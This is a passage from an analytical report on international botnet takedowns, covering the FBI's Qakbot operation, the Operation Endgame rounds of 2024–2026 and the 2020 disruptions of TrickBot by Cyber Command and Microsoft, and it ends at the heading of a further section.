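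A rule about searches is an awkward legal basis for disabling malware. The warrant let the FBI copy encryption keys, server lists, addresses and routing information as evidence. It barred changes to how the computers worked "except as provided" in the affidavit, and the uninstaller was allowed under that exception. German critics had raised much the same objection when police used a seizure order to disable Emotet. In the FBI's favour, the affidavit described the uninstaller openly, so the judge knew what the warrant would allow. Even so, the law had changed a good deal since the Coreflood case of 2011, when removal required the owners' consent.

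The warrant covered only computers in the United States, about 200,000 of the 700,000 that the FBI had identified, but the affidavit describes a file that victims' computers "throughout the world" would download. The six partner countries could supply their own legal authority for computers on their territory, but Shadowserver counts infections in 230 countries, and the published warrants give no legal basis for the operation in most of them.

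On 23 August the FBI applied for two more kinds of warrant. One required American hosting companies to hand over complete copies of the eight servers within ten days and to keep quiet about it for up to a year. The other was for the contents of 20 cryptocurrency wallets.

The FBI learned of the wallets from a file called "license.txt", which an administrator had hidden in a folder normally used for Windows updates. Anyone who holds a wallet's private keys, or the phrase that regenerates them, can move the money. The wallet affidavit says FBI staff could carry out the seizure online on their own, so they had presumably found the keys or the phrases. They had to take the money at about the same time as the botnet, because an administrator who saw his relays disappear could have emptied the wallets in minutes.

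According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025), a judge issued the wallet warrant on 25 August. The same day, the government froze about $4 million in dollar-pegged tokens, which it later seized under further warrants. The total seizure was worth $8.6 million at the time.

### The night of 25 August

Secureworks first saw the botnet distributing the police file at 23:27 UTC on Friday, 25 August 2023. That was late afternoon in Los Angeles, where the FBI office leading the operation was based, and almost half past one on Saturday morning in the Netherlands. The timing fits HSD Foundation's *Biggest Global Botnet Qakbot Dismantled in Multinational Cyber Takedown* (2023), which places the joint action overnight from Friday to Saturday.

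The agencies published no end time for the removal. An infected computer that was switched on would have reached the FBI within 80 minutes, even if the malware waited four minutes between attempts and only the last of 20 addresses worked. Most computers running that night were therefore probably free of Qakbot by the morning. Those that were switched off stayed infected until somebody turned them on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, which announced the operation on Tuesday, 29 August, still described the removal as under way. The relays were also victims' computers, and the FBI presumably left them running until last, since the others could reach the uninstaller only through them.

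Police also seized more than 50 servers, according to Krebs on Security. DutchNews.nl's *International police operation takes out Qakbot malware* (2023) reports that 22 of them were in the Netherlands, eight in Germany and six in France. This seems to conflict with Secureworks' finding that the back end had moved to Russia. The seized servers may have done supporting work, like the eight in the United States, while the controlling server was out of reach.

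The number of computers the operation cleaned is uncertain. The FBI's affidavit gives 700,000 as the number of computers, identified by their internet addresses, that had an active infection at some point between September 2022 and 15 June 2023. Shadowserver gives the same rounded figure for the operators' database, which goes back to July 2019. Neither figure is the number of computers infected on the night of the operation. Krebs on Security says the operation removed the malware from "tens of thousands" of machines, which is far lower but plausible given the experience with Emotet.

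### Twelve years, or fifteen months

The FBI told reporters that it had been investigating Qakbot since 2011, according to The Record's *US, European agencies dismantle Qakbot network used for ransomware and scams*. By the strict definition, the lead time was about twelve years, but preparing the takedown may have taken less, since a case can stay open for years with little happening in it.

The court papers give a more useful date, May 2022, when an FBI informant was in contact with somebody who called himself "admin" and wanted contact details for a Chicago law firm. Qakbot had infected the firm's network, and a ransomware group had then attacked it. On 12 May one of the firm's owners allowed the FBI to use his identity. The informant supplied a telephone number that belonged to an undercover agent, and received about $150 in bitcoin for it. A week later the extortionists called the agent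 four times to demand a ransom. The FBI traced the $150 to an address connected with Qakbot.

| Earliest dated evidence of | Date | Time until 25 August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Any FBI investigation of Qakbot | 2011 | About 12 years |
| Undercover work described in the court papers | 12 May 2022 | 15 months |
| FBI checks on servers found through the administrators' computers | June 2023 | 8 to 12 weeks |

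Fifteen months is a minimum for the active investigation. The Paris prosecutor's case number begins with 22, which suggests that the French case also dates from 2022. The period in the bottom row is also a minimum, because the FBI must have had access to the administrators' computers before it could check the servers it found through them. In that time it had to finish the map and write and test both files. The final court applications took less than a week, but they relied on evidence that the FBI could have obtained only through its covert access.

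Eurojust's *Malware network that infected more than 700.000 victims* (2023) mentions a coordination meeting where the countries shared evidence and prepared the joint action, but gives no date. Many of these agencies had worked together on Emotet, which probably saved them time.

Qakbot continued to harm victims during the preparation. In February 2023, nine months after the undercover calls, it infected a company that then lost more than $10 million in an attack by the Black Basta ransomware group. The company paid a ransom of about $3 million. The FBI has not published the date it obtained the keys, so it is unclear whether it could have acted before February 2023.

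Unlike the authorities in the Avalanche case, the FBI did not wait until it could make arrests. A senior FBI official told reporters that the operation involved no arrests, according to CyberScoop's *FBI, DOJ disrupt massive Qakbot botnet*. Even if the FBI had waited, it might never have been able to arrest operators in Russia.

### The operators without their botnet

The people behind Qakbot carried on almost without a break. Dissent relays evidence that they were still staging attacks in August 2023 while police were seizing their infrastructure.

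On 2 May 2025 a grand jury in Los Angeles charged Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian, with leading the group and developing Qakbot from 2008 onwards. The court unsealed the charges on 22 May. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) alleges that he and his accomplices found another way into companies after the takedown. They signed an employee up for a flood of email subscriptions, a "spam bomb", then posed as the IT department offering to fix the problem and tricked the employee into running malicious code or giving them access. Ransomware from the Black Basta and Cactus groups followed. The latest payments in the indictment date from January 2025. Gallyamov has not stood trial, so these remain allegations.

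The forfeiture complaint traces four ransoms to his wallets between 23 December 2024 and 24 January 2025, totalling about 74 bitcoin, or roughly $7 million at the time. Qakbot had usually earned 10 percent of a ransom, but the complaint alleges that his wallets received 70 to 80 percent of three of these ransoms and all of the fourth. He may have passed some of the money on. Still, shares this large look more like the earnings of someone who carries out attacks than of someone who sells access to other criminals.

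The takedown therefore seems to have destroyed a business without stopping the people who ran it. They lost capacity, because Qakbot infected hundreds of thousands of computers and supplied many gangs at once, whereas a spam bomb takes research and a convincing conversation for each company. But Gallyamov himself did not necessarily carry out fewer attacks. US officials attributed 40 ransomware attacks over 18 months to Qakbot before the takedown, a little over two a month. Four ransoms in about a month afterwards is not obviously an improvement, although prosecutors chose these examples and they may come from an unusually busy period.

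Taking the money did not stop the group either. In April 2025 the FBI seized over 30 more bitcoin and about $700,000 in dollar-pegged tokens. By May its total seizures from Gallyamov were worth more than $24 million, mostly because the price of bitcoin had risen. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*, prosecutors say they want to return the money to victims.

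The malware may also have stayed in use after the botnet was taken down, since Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* lists Qakbot among the targets of Operation Endgame in May 2025. When prosecutors announced the charges that month, they believed Gallyamov was in Russia.

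## Operation Endgame, 2024 to 2026: takedowns as a repeated campaign

When police took down Emotet and Qakbot, ransomware groups that had bought access from those botnets could turn to a competing loader. From 27 to 29 May 2024, European and American authorities hit six malware services at once: IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee and TrickBot. They named the action Operation Endgame, announced that it would continue, and had completed five more rounds by November 2026.

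### Six services in three days

Police arrested one person in Armenia and three in Ukraine, according to CyberScoop's *Global police operation strikes against malware infrastructure*. They also took down or disrupted more than 100 servers, 33 of them in the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *Police dismantle international ransomware network* (2024). The number of domains is less certain. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) reports more than 2,000 under police control, while the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024) reports 1,300 blocked. The German count may leave out some domains that other countries seized.

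The operation combined seven investigations, according to *Operation Endgame* (2024) by Spamhaus, a non-profit that tracks spam and malware. Three French police units divided France's share of the work, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2024). One identified SystemBC's administrator and mapped its servers. Another identified Pikabot's administrator and arrested him in Ukraine with Ukrainian help. The third found a leading figure behind Bumblebee and questioned him in Armenia, where local authorities arranged searches at very short notice.

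Spamhaus reports that police removed malware from more than ten thousand computers, although investigators had identified several million infected ones over the previous year. Part of the gap must reflect the same counting problem as with Emotet and Qakbot, but many computers probably stayed infected. In Computer Weekly's *Europol sting operation smokes multiple botnets* (2024), Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace warned that attackers could reactivate such computers if they regained control of a seized domain.

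### The case for hitting competitors together

The Dutch police said taking down the botnets together disrupted many criminals' infrastructure at the same time. A ransomware group that loses one supplier of access can normally rent from another the next day. If several suppliers disappear at once, the group has to find a new one while their other customers are also looking.

The suppliers also helped one another. The German ministry describes the targets as several groups that partly cooperated, and Emotet had returned in 2021 through machines infected with TrickBot. The takedown of Emotet alone had left TrickBot in place and alerted Qakbot's operators. When police act against all the groups at once, the others have less time to learn from the first seizure.

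The drawback of a joint strike is that it has to wait for the slowest investigation. If each of seven investigations independently has an 80 percent chance of being ready by a given date, the chance that all seven are ready is 0.8^7, or about 21 percent. Waiting had a visible downside in 2024, because IcedID's operators had already dismantled their botnet in November 2023, according to Secureworks researchers quoted by CyberScoop. Spamhaus writes of only "the remnants" of Bumblebee. A repeated campaign eases this problem because planners can move an unfinished case to the next round instead of delaying the others.

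### How long the first round took to prepare

Eurojust traces the investigations back to the Emotet takedown of January 2021. Emotet's operators had gone on to create the new botnets, so investigators found their next targets by continuing to follow them, and some of the suspects in 2024 had worked on Emotet. German authorities date the operation itself to 2022. The Paris prosecutors give the only exact date, 1 May 2022, when they opened a single case covering several competing loaders.

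That makes the lead time just under 25 months by the French date, or 40 months if it starts with Emotet. The longer figure can't apply to every target, because nobody could have been investigating Bumblebee in January 2021, before researchers first discovered it that September. The shorter figure is the better estimate for the first round as a whole, and it is close to the 29 months the Germans spent on Emotet. Those 25 months also overlap with the preparation for Qakbot, which the Paris prosecutors describe as part of the same line of work.

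Some of the legal preparation in 2024 was for a seizure that investigators could not yet make. According to Eurojust, they were monitoring the cryptocurrency transactions of the suspect who had earned at least €69 million in rental income, and already had permission to seize the money as soon as they could reach it. They would not have to go to court while he moved it.

### The rounds that followed

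The table lists each round's main targets and server counts. The counts are a poor measure of how badly a round hurt the criminals, because some malware runs from a few central servers and some from a separate server for each customer.

| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–29 May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, TrickBot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | Four arrests |
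| April 2025 | Smokeloader's customers | No figure published | No figure published | Five detentions and interrogations |
| 19–22 May 2025 | Bumblebee, TrickBot, Qakbot, DanaBot and others | About 300 | 650 | 20 international arrest warrants |
| 10–13 November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | One arrest |
| 15–19 June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | 14,971 websites cleaned |
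| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | 681 websites cleaned |

The April 2025 round used evidence seized in the first. Smokeloader's operator, known as "Superstar", had sold access to infected computers and kept a database of his customers. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes how police seized the database in 2024 and used it to find those customers, who had used the access for anything from ransomware to spying through webcams. Police visited some of them only to talk.

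In May 2025 the coalition again targeted Bumblebee and TrickBot, according to Eurojust, which counts 37 identified suspects. Germany's BKA attributed the result to "months of investigations", according to Euro Security's *BKA* (2025). Those months presumably cover only the work for that round, because German and American investigators had known about TrickBot and Qakbot for years.

The November 2025 targets were Rhadamanthys, an infostealer, which copies passwords and other sensitive data from a computer; VenomRAT, a remote access trojan, which lets a criminal control a computer from a distance; and Elysium, a botnet. Greek police arrested VenomRAT's main suspect on 3 November, a week before the action days. The arrest could have warned others, but the planners evidently accepted that risk. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation*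 (2025) reports that the agency posted an expert on site to handle urgent requests between prosecutors.

In June 2026 the coalition acted against SocGholish, a loader in use since 2017 that its operators disguised as a browser update and planted on hacked WordPress sites. Dutch police removed malware and hidden entrances from 14,971 of these sites. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* links SocGholish to the Russian criminal group Evil Corp. Its headline says the authorities seized over €41 million in cryptocurrency, but the text says they "flagged" the money, which restricts its use. An exchange can refuse to handle flagged coins while the criminals still hold the keys.

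### AI in the June 2026 investigation

The other two targets in June were Amadey, a loader, and StealC, an infostealer that criminals often used with it. Microsoft had been tracking Amadey with several security companies, while Europol, the EU's police agency, was investigating StealC with German, Dutch and Danish police. The two groups combined their data.

Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes how investigators used AI tools, including the company's assistant Copilot, to analyse the malware by asking questions in plain English instead of reading the code by hand. Microsoft says this cut hours or days of work to minutes. It helped the investigators notice that Amadey and StealC relied on the same infrastructure, although separate criminals had developed them. Microsoft's lawyers could then treat the two as one conspiracy under RICO, an American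 law against organised crime, and bring a single case. The company's cybercrime unit disrupted more than 200 command-and-control servers.

Microsoft did not publish a figure for the time saved across the whole investigation, and a large saving on one task can be a small saving overall. If investigators spend three weeks of a 15-month preparation waiting for malware analysis, making the analysis instant shortens the preparation by about 5 percent. Discovering the shared infrastructure may have saved much more time by replacing two legal cases with one, but nobody has measured that. Microsoft also sells Copilot, so it has a reason to emphasise the tool's role.

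Much of the other work had been done beforehand. The security company Bitsight had followed Amadey for a long time and StealC more recently. Its *Amadey and StealC* (2026) lists what it already had when the operation came together: programs that extracted server addresses from new malware samples, imitation bots that could communicate with the criminals' servers, and domains it had sinkholed. Bitsight and two other companies supplied server lists and encryption keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*.

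Researchers had also broken into StealC's servers. The security company Proofpoint and IBM's X-Force team got in through a flaw they found in its control panel, according to SC Media's *StealC infrastructure takedown assisted by AI analysis, C2 infiltration*. The security company SpyCloud says the flaw was gone from updated panels by February 2026, four months before the takedown. Covert access like this can disappear before anyone is ready to use it for a takedown.

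### StealC after June

StealC is harder to remove than a botnet with one central server, because each customer runs a separate copy. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) explains that a customer buys an installer, sets up a control panel on a server and uses it to build malware for distribution. Proofpoint found that each sample contains the full address of its own server. Seizing that server cuts off the samples that point to it, but the customer can install the panel on another server and build new ones.

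An infostealer also does its damage quickly. The malware registers with the server, uploads what it finds and reports that it has finished. A takedown after that can't get the passwords back, so the victim has to change them. Shadowserver received records of about 29.5 million thefts from some 385,000 devices, dated from 4 July 2025 to 16 June 2026. Those dates don't show when police got into the servers, since investigators could have copied the whole year's records in one day.

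The action did not end StealC. In November 2026, Europol announced the takedown of 102 more StealC servers. *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026) reports these takedowns as part of that week's action. In *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026), the Dutch police instead say that they had been watching continuously for new StealC servers since June and that 102 were down "by now", 80 of which they had taken down themselves.

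The Dutch description is probably right, because the Dutch did most of the work. The 102 StealC servers would then be the total seized over 21 weeks, about five a week, and the 235 servers announced in November would include both those taken in a one-week strike and those taken in five months of smaller seizures. The published counts for CastleRAT (120), Gootloader (14) and StealC (102) add up to 236, one more than the announced total, so the authorities may have counted one server twice.

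Some of the 102 servers may have been running unnoticed in June, but the police account suggests that most were new, so StealC's customers were rebuilding in considerable numbers. Proofpoint had counted 296 servers for StealC and Amadey together in the June action.

The police were also much faster the second time. Emotet had stayed active on and off for more than a year after its return, but with StealC the police began removing replacement servers without waiting for another action day. They already knew how the malware communicated and could recognise a new server, and they had partners in other countries who could act on a request. The Dutch police haven't published how long each replacement stayed online. That figure matters most because a server may cost a criminal more than it earns if it lasts two days, but can pay for itself many times over if it lasts two months.

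In its independent data, SpyCloud found no massive drop in daily infections after June, a discouraging result for the first strike. StealC had been declining before the takedown as criminals moved to Vidar, a competing infostealer whose rewritten version came out in October 2025. SpyCloud still estimated that the takedown had prevented some infections. Its figures end in early July, before most of the follow-up seizures could have had an effect.

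### A newer target and an older one

The November 2026 round also shows that authorities can take down targets of very different ages in the same week. Researchers have known about CastleRAT, a remote access trojan, only since 2025. The lead time was therefore at most about 22 months, and probably less, because malware usually circulates for a while before police open a case. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that CastleRAT's defences against detection made it hard to identify. The authorities still seized 120 servers and 39 domains.

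Gootloader had been causing losses since 2018. Its operators pushed hacked WordPress sites up the search results and infected the computers of people who downloaded fake legal documents from them. The US Department of Justice links it to at least 25,000 infections and about $28.8 million in losses, Otto reports. The Dutch police say it could not be taken down for a long time because its operators used a complex method and kept changing it. The police credit international cooperation with making the takedown possible.

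Preparation against CastleRAT took at most 22 months, so a coalition that already exists does not always need two years for a new target. This does not establish that Endgame has made preparation faster, because 22 months is only slightly below the 25 months for the first round, and nobody has published the date on which the CastleRAT investigation began.

### What carries over from round to round

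The same people have worked on several of these operations. *Operation Endgame* (Kiefer and Badiu, 2024) is a conference presentation by two of them. Nick Kiefer of the BKA worked on Emotet, led the German part of the Qakbot takedown and then joined Endgame. Bogdan Badiu coordinated both Emotet and Endgame at Europol. Investigators who have worked together before know whom to call and which information their counterparts can legally use.

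Prosecutors have a similar arrangement through Eurojust, which has supported the Endgame countries since 2022 and held five coordination meetings for the first round. According to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), the agency brought the authorities together before the June action week and kept a channel open during it for judicial follow-up. The Frankfurt and Paris cybercrime prosecutors took part in May 2024, November 2025 and June 2026.

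The channels for warning victims have changed least. In May 2024 the police gave stolen credentials to Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether criminals have their passwords, and to DIVD, a Dutch group that reports security problems to those affected. DIVD (2024) was notifying victims on the day the coalition announced the action. Both organisations received data again in November 2025, June 2026 and November 2026. In June 2026, Shadowserver sent its report on websites at risk from SocGholish before the action week ended. Without these channels, police would have had to seize millions of passwords and then negotiate who could receive them.

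Dutch police also have Melissa, a standing partnership with security companies, which Computable says they used for the first round. Companies such as Bitsight bring their own tracking, which they maintain for their customers whether or not police are planning an operation.

Investigators have to map each target from scratch. For the May 2025 action, Team Cymru and its partners worked out how DanaBot's servers were arranged. *Inside DanaBot's Infrastructure* describes at least five or six second-tier servers active at any time, some dedicated to one customer and some shared. That knowledge doesn't help against Rhadamanthys. For each kind of malware, investigators also need new encryption keys and new imitation bots, and they have to identify different suspects.

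Tools and legal authority can be partly reused. An uninstaller for a Windows botnet can't clean a website, so the SocGholish action in June needed a different method. Gootloader also spread through hacked WordPress sites, so when the partners cleaned 681 sites in November, the Dutch police could probably reuse some of what they had learned from SocGholish. A court order usually names particular targets, so lawyers need a new order for new targets, though they can start from an application that a judge has already accepted. New countries may also join. Police from Bulgaria, Moldova and Poland took part in November 2026, and even an established coalition has to explain the case to any newcomer.

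Of the four jobs that take up lead time, repetition therefore helps most with synchronising the partners and least with access and mapping. This would explain why the rounds now come every five to seven months. Each target may still take longer than that to prepare, because investigators can work on several in parallel and strike whichever are ready.

### Whether the targets recovered

The coalition described its May 2025 round as the ransomware "kill chain broken at its source", but the same announcement says the round targeted successor groups that had re-emerged after the 2024 takedowns. The second statement deserves more weight because it counts against the coalition that made it.

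Independent evidence also suggests that the market replaced what it lost. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, describes loaders in 2025 as resilient, with high turnover after the first Endgame round. Latrodectus expanded, and MintsLoader and CastleLoader became more prominent. This seriously limits the strategy of hitting competitors together, because police can only strike the services they have prepared for, and the rest gain customers.

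Some botnets also returned after being taken down. DanaBot was active again in November 2025, about six months after its takedown, with rebuilt servers partly hidden behind the anonymity network Tor, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). TechTarget notes that TrickBot's operators had quickly restored it after Microsoft nearly eliminated it in 2020, so the 2024 action against it was a second attempt.

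High turnover still makes work for criminals. A ransomware group that loses its supplier has to find a new one, learn its tools and decide whether to trust it, knowing that police have arrested the last supplier's customers. Arnold (2026), writing for Spamhaus, found that criminals were still adapting in the second half of 2025 but had fewer safe places to host control servers, partly because of police pressure and partly because some hosting companies had become stricter.

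In 2024, Don Smith of Secureworks set a more realistic goal than the official announcements did. He did not expect police to reach the core of some criminal groups, but thought they could reduce the scale at which those groups operate. DanaBot's six months offline and the steady removal of StealC servers fit that aim. But the number of servers seized doesn't measure the scale of attacks, and SpyCloud's infection data suggest that the scale of StealC attacks had not fallen by much, at least in the first weeks.

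## TrickBot, 2020: a disruption carried out against a deadline

In autumn 2020, the US military and a coalition led by Microsoft each moved to disrupt TrickBot before the US presidential election on 3 November, apparently without coordinating. American officials feared that ransomware could lock voter rolls or disrupt voting, and TrickBot was a likely way for attackers to deliver it. TrickBot had begun in 2016 as malware for stealing online-banking logins. By 2020 it had infected more than a million devices, and its operators were using it mostly to prepare ransomware attacks.

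A disruption meant to protect an election has to happen before the vote, but not too early if its effects are temporary. If the operators can rebuild in two weeks, an action in August does little for a vote in November. The deadline may therefore have made Microsoft wait as much as hurry. MSSP Alert reports that the company began working on its strategy in April but did not finalise the plan until October, to leave the operators little time to regroup.

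### A dead-end address

On 22 September somebody sent a false configuration file to computers infected with TrickBot. The botnet's operators used configuration files to tell these machines which servers to contact. According to the security company Intel 471, as reported by Krebs on Security (2020), the false file gave the server's address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. A machine that followed the file would have tried to connect to itself and received no instructions. The same thing happened on 1 October. CrowdStrike's *WIZARD SPIDER Update* describes a September file with a slightly different address that also led to no server, so there may have been more than one version.

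Around the time of the second file, somebody also added millions of fake victims to the operators' database. The database had held data from 2.7 million computers at the end of September and suddenly showed more than seven million, some with names suggesting that they belonged to the Department of Defense or large banks.

The Washington Post report *Cyber Command has sought to disrupt the world's largest botnet* (Nakashima, 2020) attributed the campaign to US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, citing four unnamed officials. Another official confirmed an operation to CyberScoop, which reported it in *Cyber Command, Microsoft take action against TrickBot botnet before Election Day*. The command declined to comment.

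The operators showed signs of restoring the botnet the day after the first false file was sent, and a researcher who monitored them told Nakashima that most activity resumed within two to three days. CrowdStrike identified almost 10,000 downloads of the file, equivalent to about 1 percent of a million infected machines, though it may have missed some.

The operators may still have been able to regain control of even those machines. The false file left the malware on them, and TrickBot had a fallback domain on EmerDNS, a naming system with no central registry that a court could order to hand over the name. The police file used against Emotet four months later was harder to undo because it also changed the encryption keys.

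The first strike came six weeks before the election and its effect lasted days, so it could not have protected the vote on its own. The officials who spoke to Nakashima wanted it to distract the operators, as part of a policy of repeatedly setting adversaries back, and did not expect it to dismantle the botnet. Chesney (2020) made the best case for this approach in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot*, arguing that each time the operators regained control of their machines, they might also restore the route Cyber Command had used to hijack them. The approach would have required many more strikes, and press reports described only two.

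### Microsoft's copyright claim

Microsoft and an association through which banks share information about threats sued TrickBot's unidentified operators in a civil court. Microsoft obtained a court order in Virginia the week before it announced its action on 12 October. Earlier takedown cases had relied on computer fraud, trademark infringement or trespass, but this one included a new claim, copyright infringement. TrickBot's malware contained code from the Windows 8 software development kit, which Microsoft supplies to people who write Windows programs. *Thoughts on the Future Implications of Microsoft's Legal Approach* (Bentham's Gaze) explains that Microsoft treated this malicious reuse as infringement.

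Copyright infringement is easier to prove than financial harm because the copied code is in the malware itself. ZDNet reported that plaintiffs in earlier cases usually had to show that the malware was costing victims money in a particular jurisdiction, which meant finding those victims. Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) adds that more countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws. But criminals can read court filings, and Bentham's Gaze points out that they could rewrite their malware without Microsoft's code.

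The order allowed Microsoft and its partners to disable the servers' internet addresses, make their contents inaccessible, suspend services to the operators and block them from renting more servers. The operators were probably beyond the court's reach, so the court directed the order at hosting companies in six US states. According to *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021), Microsoft could also ask these companies to act against addresses it found later. This gave the order some of the flexibility of the German "hybrid" order against Emotet, though Microsoft also went back to court for further orders.

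### Company lawsuits as a route to disruption

Microsoft had been bringing such cases since Waledac in 2010. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) describes the procedure from the company's side. Microsoft first maps the malware's servers and domains, which takes time. It then sues the operators, usually without knowing their names, and asks for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Over the following months it tries to identify and notify the defendants, and if nobody appears, the court can issue a default judgment. In the case against Necurs, a spam botnet, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York made a March 2020 injunction permanent in September 2021.

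This route suits a deadline because the company can act before anyone has identified or arrested a suspect, and can choose the date once it has the evidence. But an American court order binds only companies within the court's jurisdiction, and hosting companies elsewhere may want a request from their own government.

Lubin and Marinotti, both law professors, object that courts designed temporary orders to preserve the status quo until a trial, whereas Microsoft uses them to complete the takedown. They also doubt that judges can check a list of server addresses when they hear from only one side. In 2014, Microsoft's action against a botnet of 18,000 machines cut off nearly five million legitimate subdomains. Hogan-Burney, a Microsoft manager, and Ramsey, a litigator, reply that judges deal with difficult technology all the time and that victims can't wait for an ideal legal framework. They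 blame the 2014 outage on faulty implementation and say Microsoft has since changed its planning.

Defendants do occasionally appear in court. Google sued two alleged botnet operators in 2021, and SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* recounts that they persuaded the court to set aside an initial default and lost only after failing to cooperate with the exchange of evidence. But they contested the case after the restraining order had been issued, so their doing so would not have helped a bystander whose website had gone offline in the meantime. The objection about third parties is therefore the stronger one, though it is weaker in TrickBot's case because the order listed individual server addresses.

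CSIS's *Civil Takedowns*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes takedown cases as rare, slow to prepare and limited to a few rich firms, and proposes a specialised court. Microsoft has made its own court orders last longer. Its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes "Court Monitor" arrangements that let the company remove new servers quickly as they appear. One, in a case against Chinese spies that began in December 2021, ran until June 2025. A company still needs a known target and an initial court order to get such an arrangement.

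### Sixty-nine servers, then fifty-nine more

The first results looked poor. Microsoft told CyberScoop that all the American servers named in the order were offline by the evening of 12 October. But Krebs (2020) noted in *Microsoft Uses Trademark Law to Disrupt Trickbot Botnet* that a public tracker still showed six working controllers, all of which had first appeared within the previous 48 hours. Intel 471 saw no significant impact that day, and CrowdStrike reported later that week that TrickBot was back at its usual pace.

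Microsoft kept going, and on 20 October it published a count of the servers it had identified and disabled by the 18th.

| Servers | Identified | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| In use when the action began | 69 | 62 |
| Added by the operators afterwards | 59 | 58 |
| Total | 128 | 120 |

The 94 percent in Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) is a share of the servers Microsoft knew about, so it excludes any the company missed.

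Intel 471's *Global Trickbot disruption operation shows promise* (2020) provided an outside check. It examined a copy of TrickBot that criminals had distributed on 19 October. None of the 16 control servers listed in the copy answered. Only six were in the United States, all at one provider. The others were in Germany, Romania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the Netherlands and Turkmenistan, so the disruption had gone well beyond the American court's reach. Intel 471 had seen no significant effect eight days earlier, but now judged that the operation was having success.

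The speed of the follow-up probably explains the change. Microsoft says it sometimes found a new server, located its host, settled the legal method and had the server disabled in under three hours. One host took less than six minutes. If the operators added 59 servers over about ten days, they added roughly six a day. Multiplying that rate by the number of days each server lasted gives the average number running at once. If each lasted three hours, the average would be 6 × 3/24, or 0.75, so most of the time the operators would have had one working replacement or none. If each lasted a week, they would have had about 42. Three hours was probably one of the better results, but even if each server lasted a full day, the operators would have had only about six.

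The disruption also depended heavily on hosting providers. A few controllers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan were still responding on 20 October. However quickly Microsoft finds a server, it can keep running if nobody will switch it off.

### What stayed out of reach

Microsoft had not yet disabled seven of the original 69 servers. These seven were infected devices such as routers, and internet providers had to clean them without cutting off the customers who used them. The operators still controlled the fallback domain on 12 October, according to Intel 471 findings reproduced by Nasni Consultants. TrickBot also had several layers of servers. ESET (2020), a security company that worked with Microsoft, explains that an infected machine used one list of servers to download a second list, and that some of the malware's plugins had their own servers.

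TrickBot remained on the infected computers because neither effort included an uninstaller. Microsoft planned to have internet providers help clean them, which is a slow process.

The operators also had other ways into victims' networks. They increasingly used BazarLoader, a separate loader, and from 14 October Emotet was installing TrickBot on machines it had infected. Microsoft took this help from a competing group as a sign that the operators were scrambling. But ESET had often seen Emotet deliver TrickBot until those campaigns stopped in April 2020, so the old arrangement may just have resumed. CrowdStrike counted over a dozen confirmed ransomware cases by TrickBot's operators between the first false file and mid-October.

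TrickBot lasted much longer than the disruption. In November 2021, thirteen months later, it was still working well enough to help rebuild Emotet, and in May 2024 it was among the first targets of Operation Endgame.

### Whether it worked

Nobody involved in the disruption had promised to destroy TrickBot, so its survival doesn't mean the disruption failed. Microsoft said its aim had always been to disrupt TrickBot during peak election activity, and it expected the operators to try to revive the botnet. Symantec, another partner, told SC Media that complete eradication would probably require governments in several jurisdictions.

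Microsoft's action was fairly successful by that narrower standard. Two weeks before the vote, the newest copies of TrickBot could not reach any of the servers on their lists. Microsoft now says the action prevented the potential deployment of ransomware against voting infrastructure. That claim is harder to accept, because Chesney noted at the time that the Post's report gave no sign of specific intelligence about such an attack, and anyone who did plan one could have used BazarLoader instead. The action was worth doing, but it only made one route less reliable for a few weeks.

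TrickBot's opponents, like Emotet's, had prepared for a long time. ESET had tracked TrickBot's control servers since early 2017, and Microsoft had studied the infrastructure for years before spending six months planning the action. A lack of preparation therefore probably does not explain why TrickBot recovered quickly while Emotet was gone for nearly ten months.

The operations against Emotet and TrickBot differed in access and coordination. The police who took down Emotet controlled its central servers, held court orders and acted together. In the TrickBot case, Cyber Command had the access, while Microsoft had the court order and the cooperation of the hosting companies. According to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog, Microsoft learned only after it had begun that someone else was already attacking the same servers. Together, they might have been able to send infected machines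 a file that permanently locked the operators out. This is speculation, because nobody has published how far Cyber Command's access went, and TrickBot's fallback domain would still have been a problem. Comparing two botnets with different designs can't show what another year of preparation would have achieved.

The authorities had waited for arrests with Avalanche, but the election ruled that out for TrickBot. US prosecutors had arrest warrants for people behind TrickBot by August 2020, but Alla Witte, one of its developers, was not arrested until February 2021, three months after the vote.

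## Sality, Glassworm and Kimwolf, 2026: decentralised and fast-growing botnets

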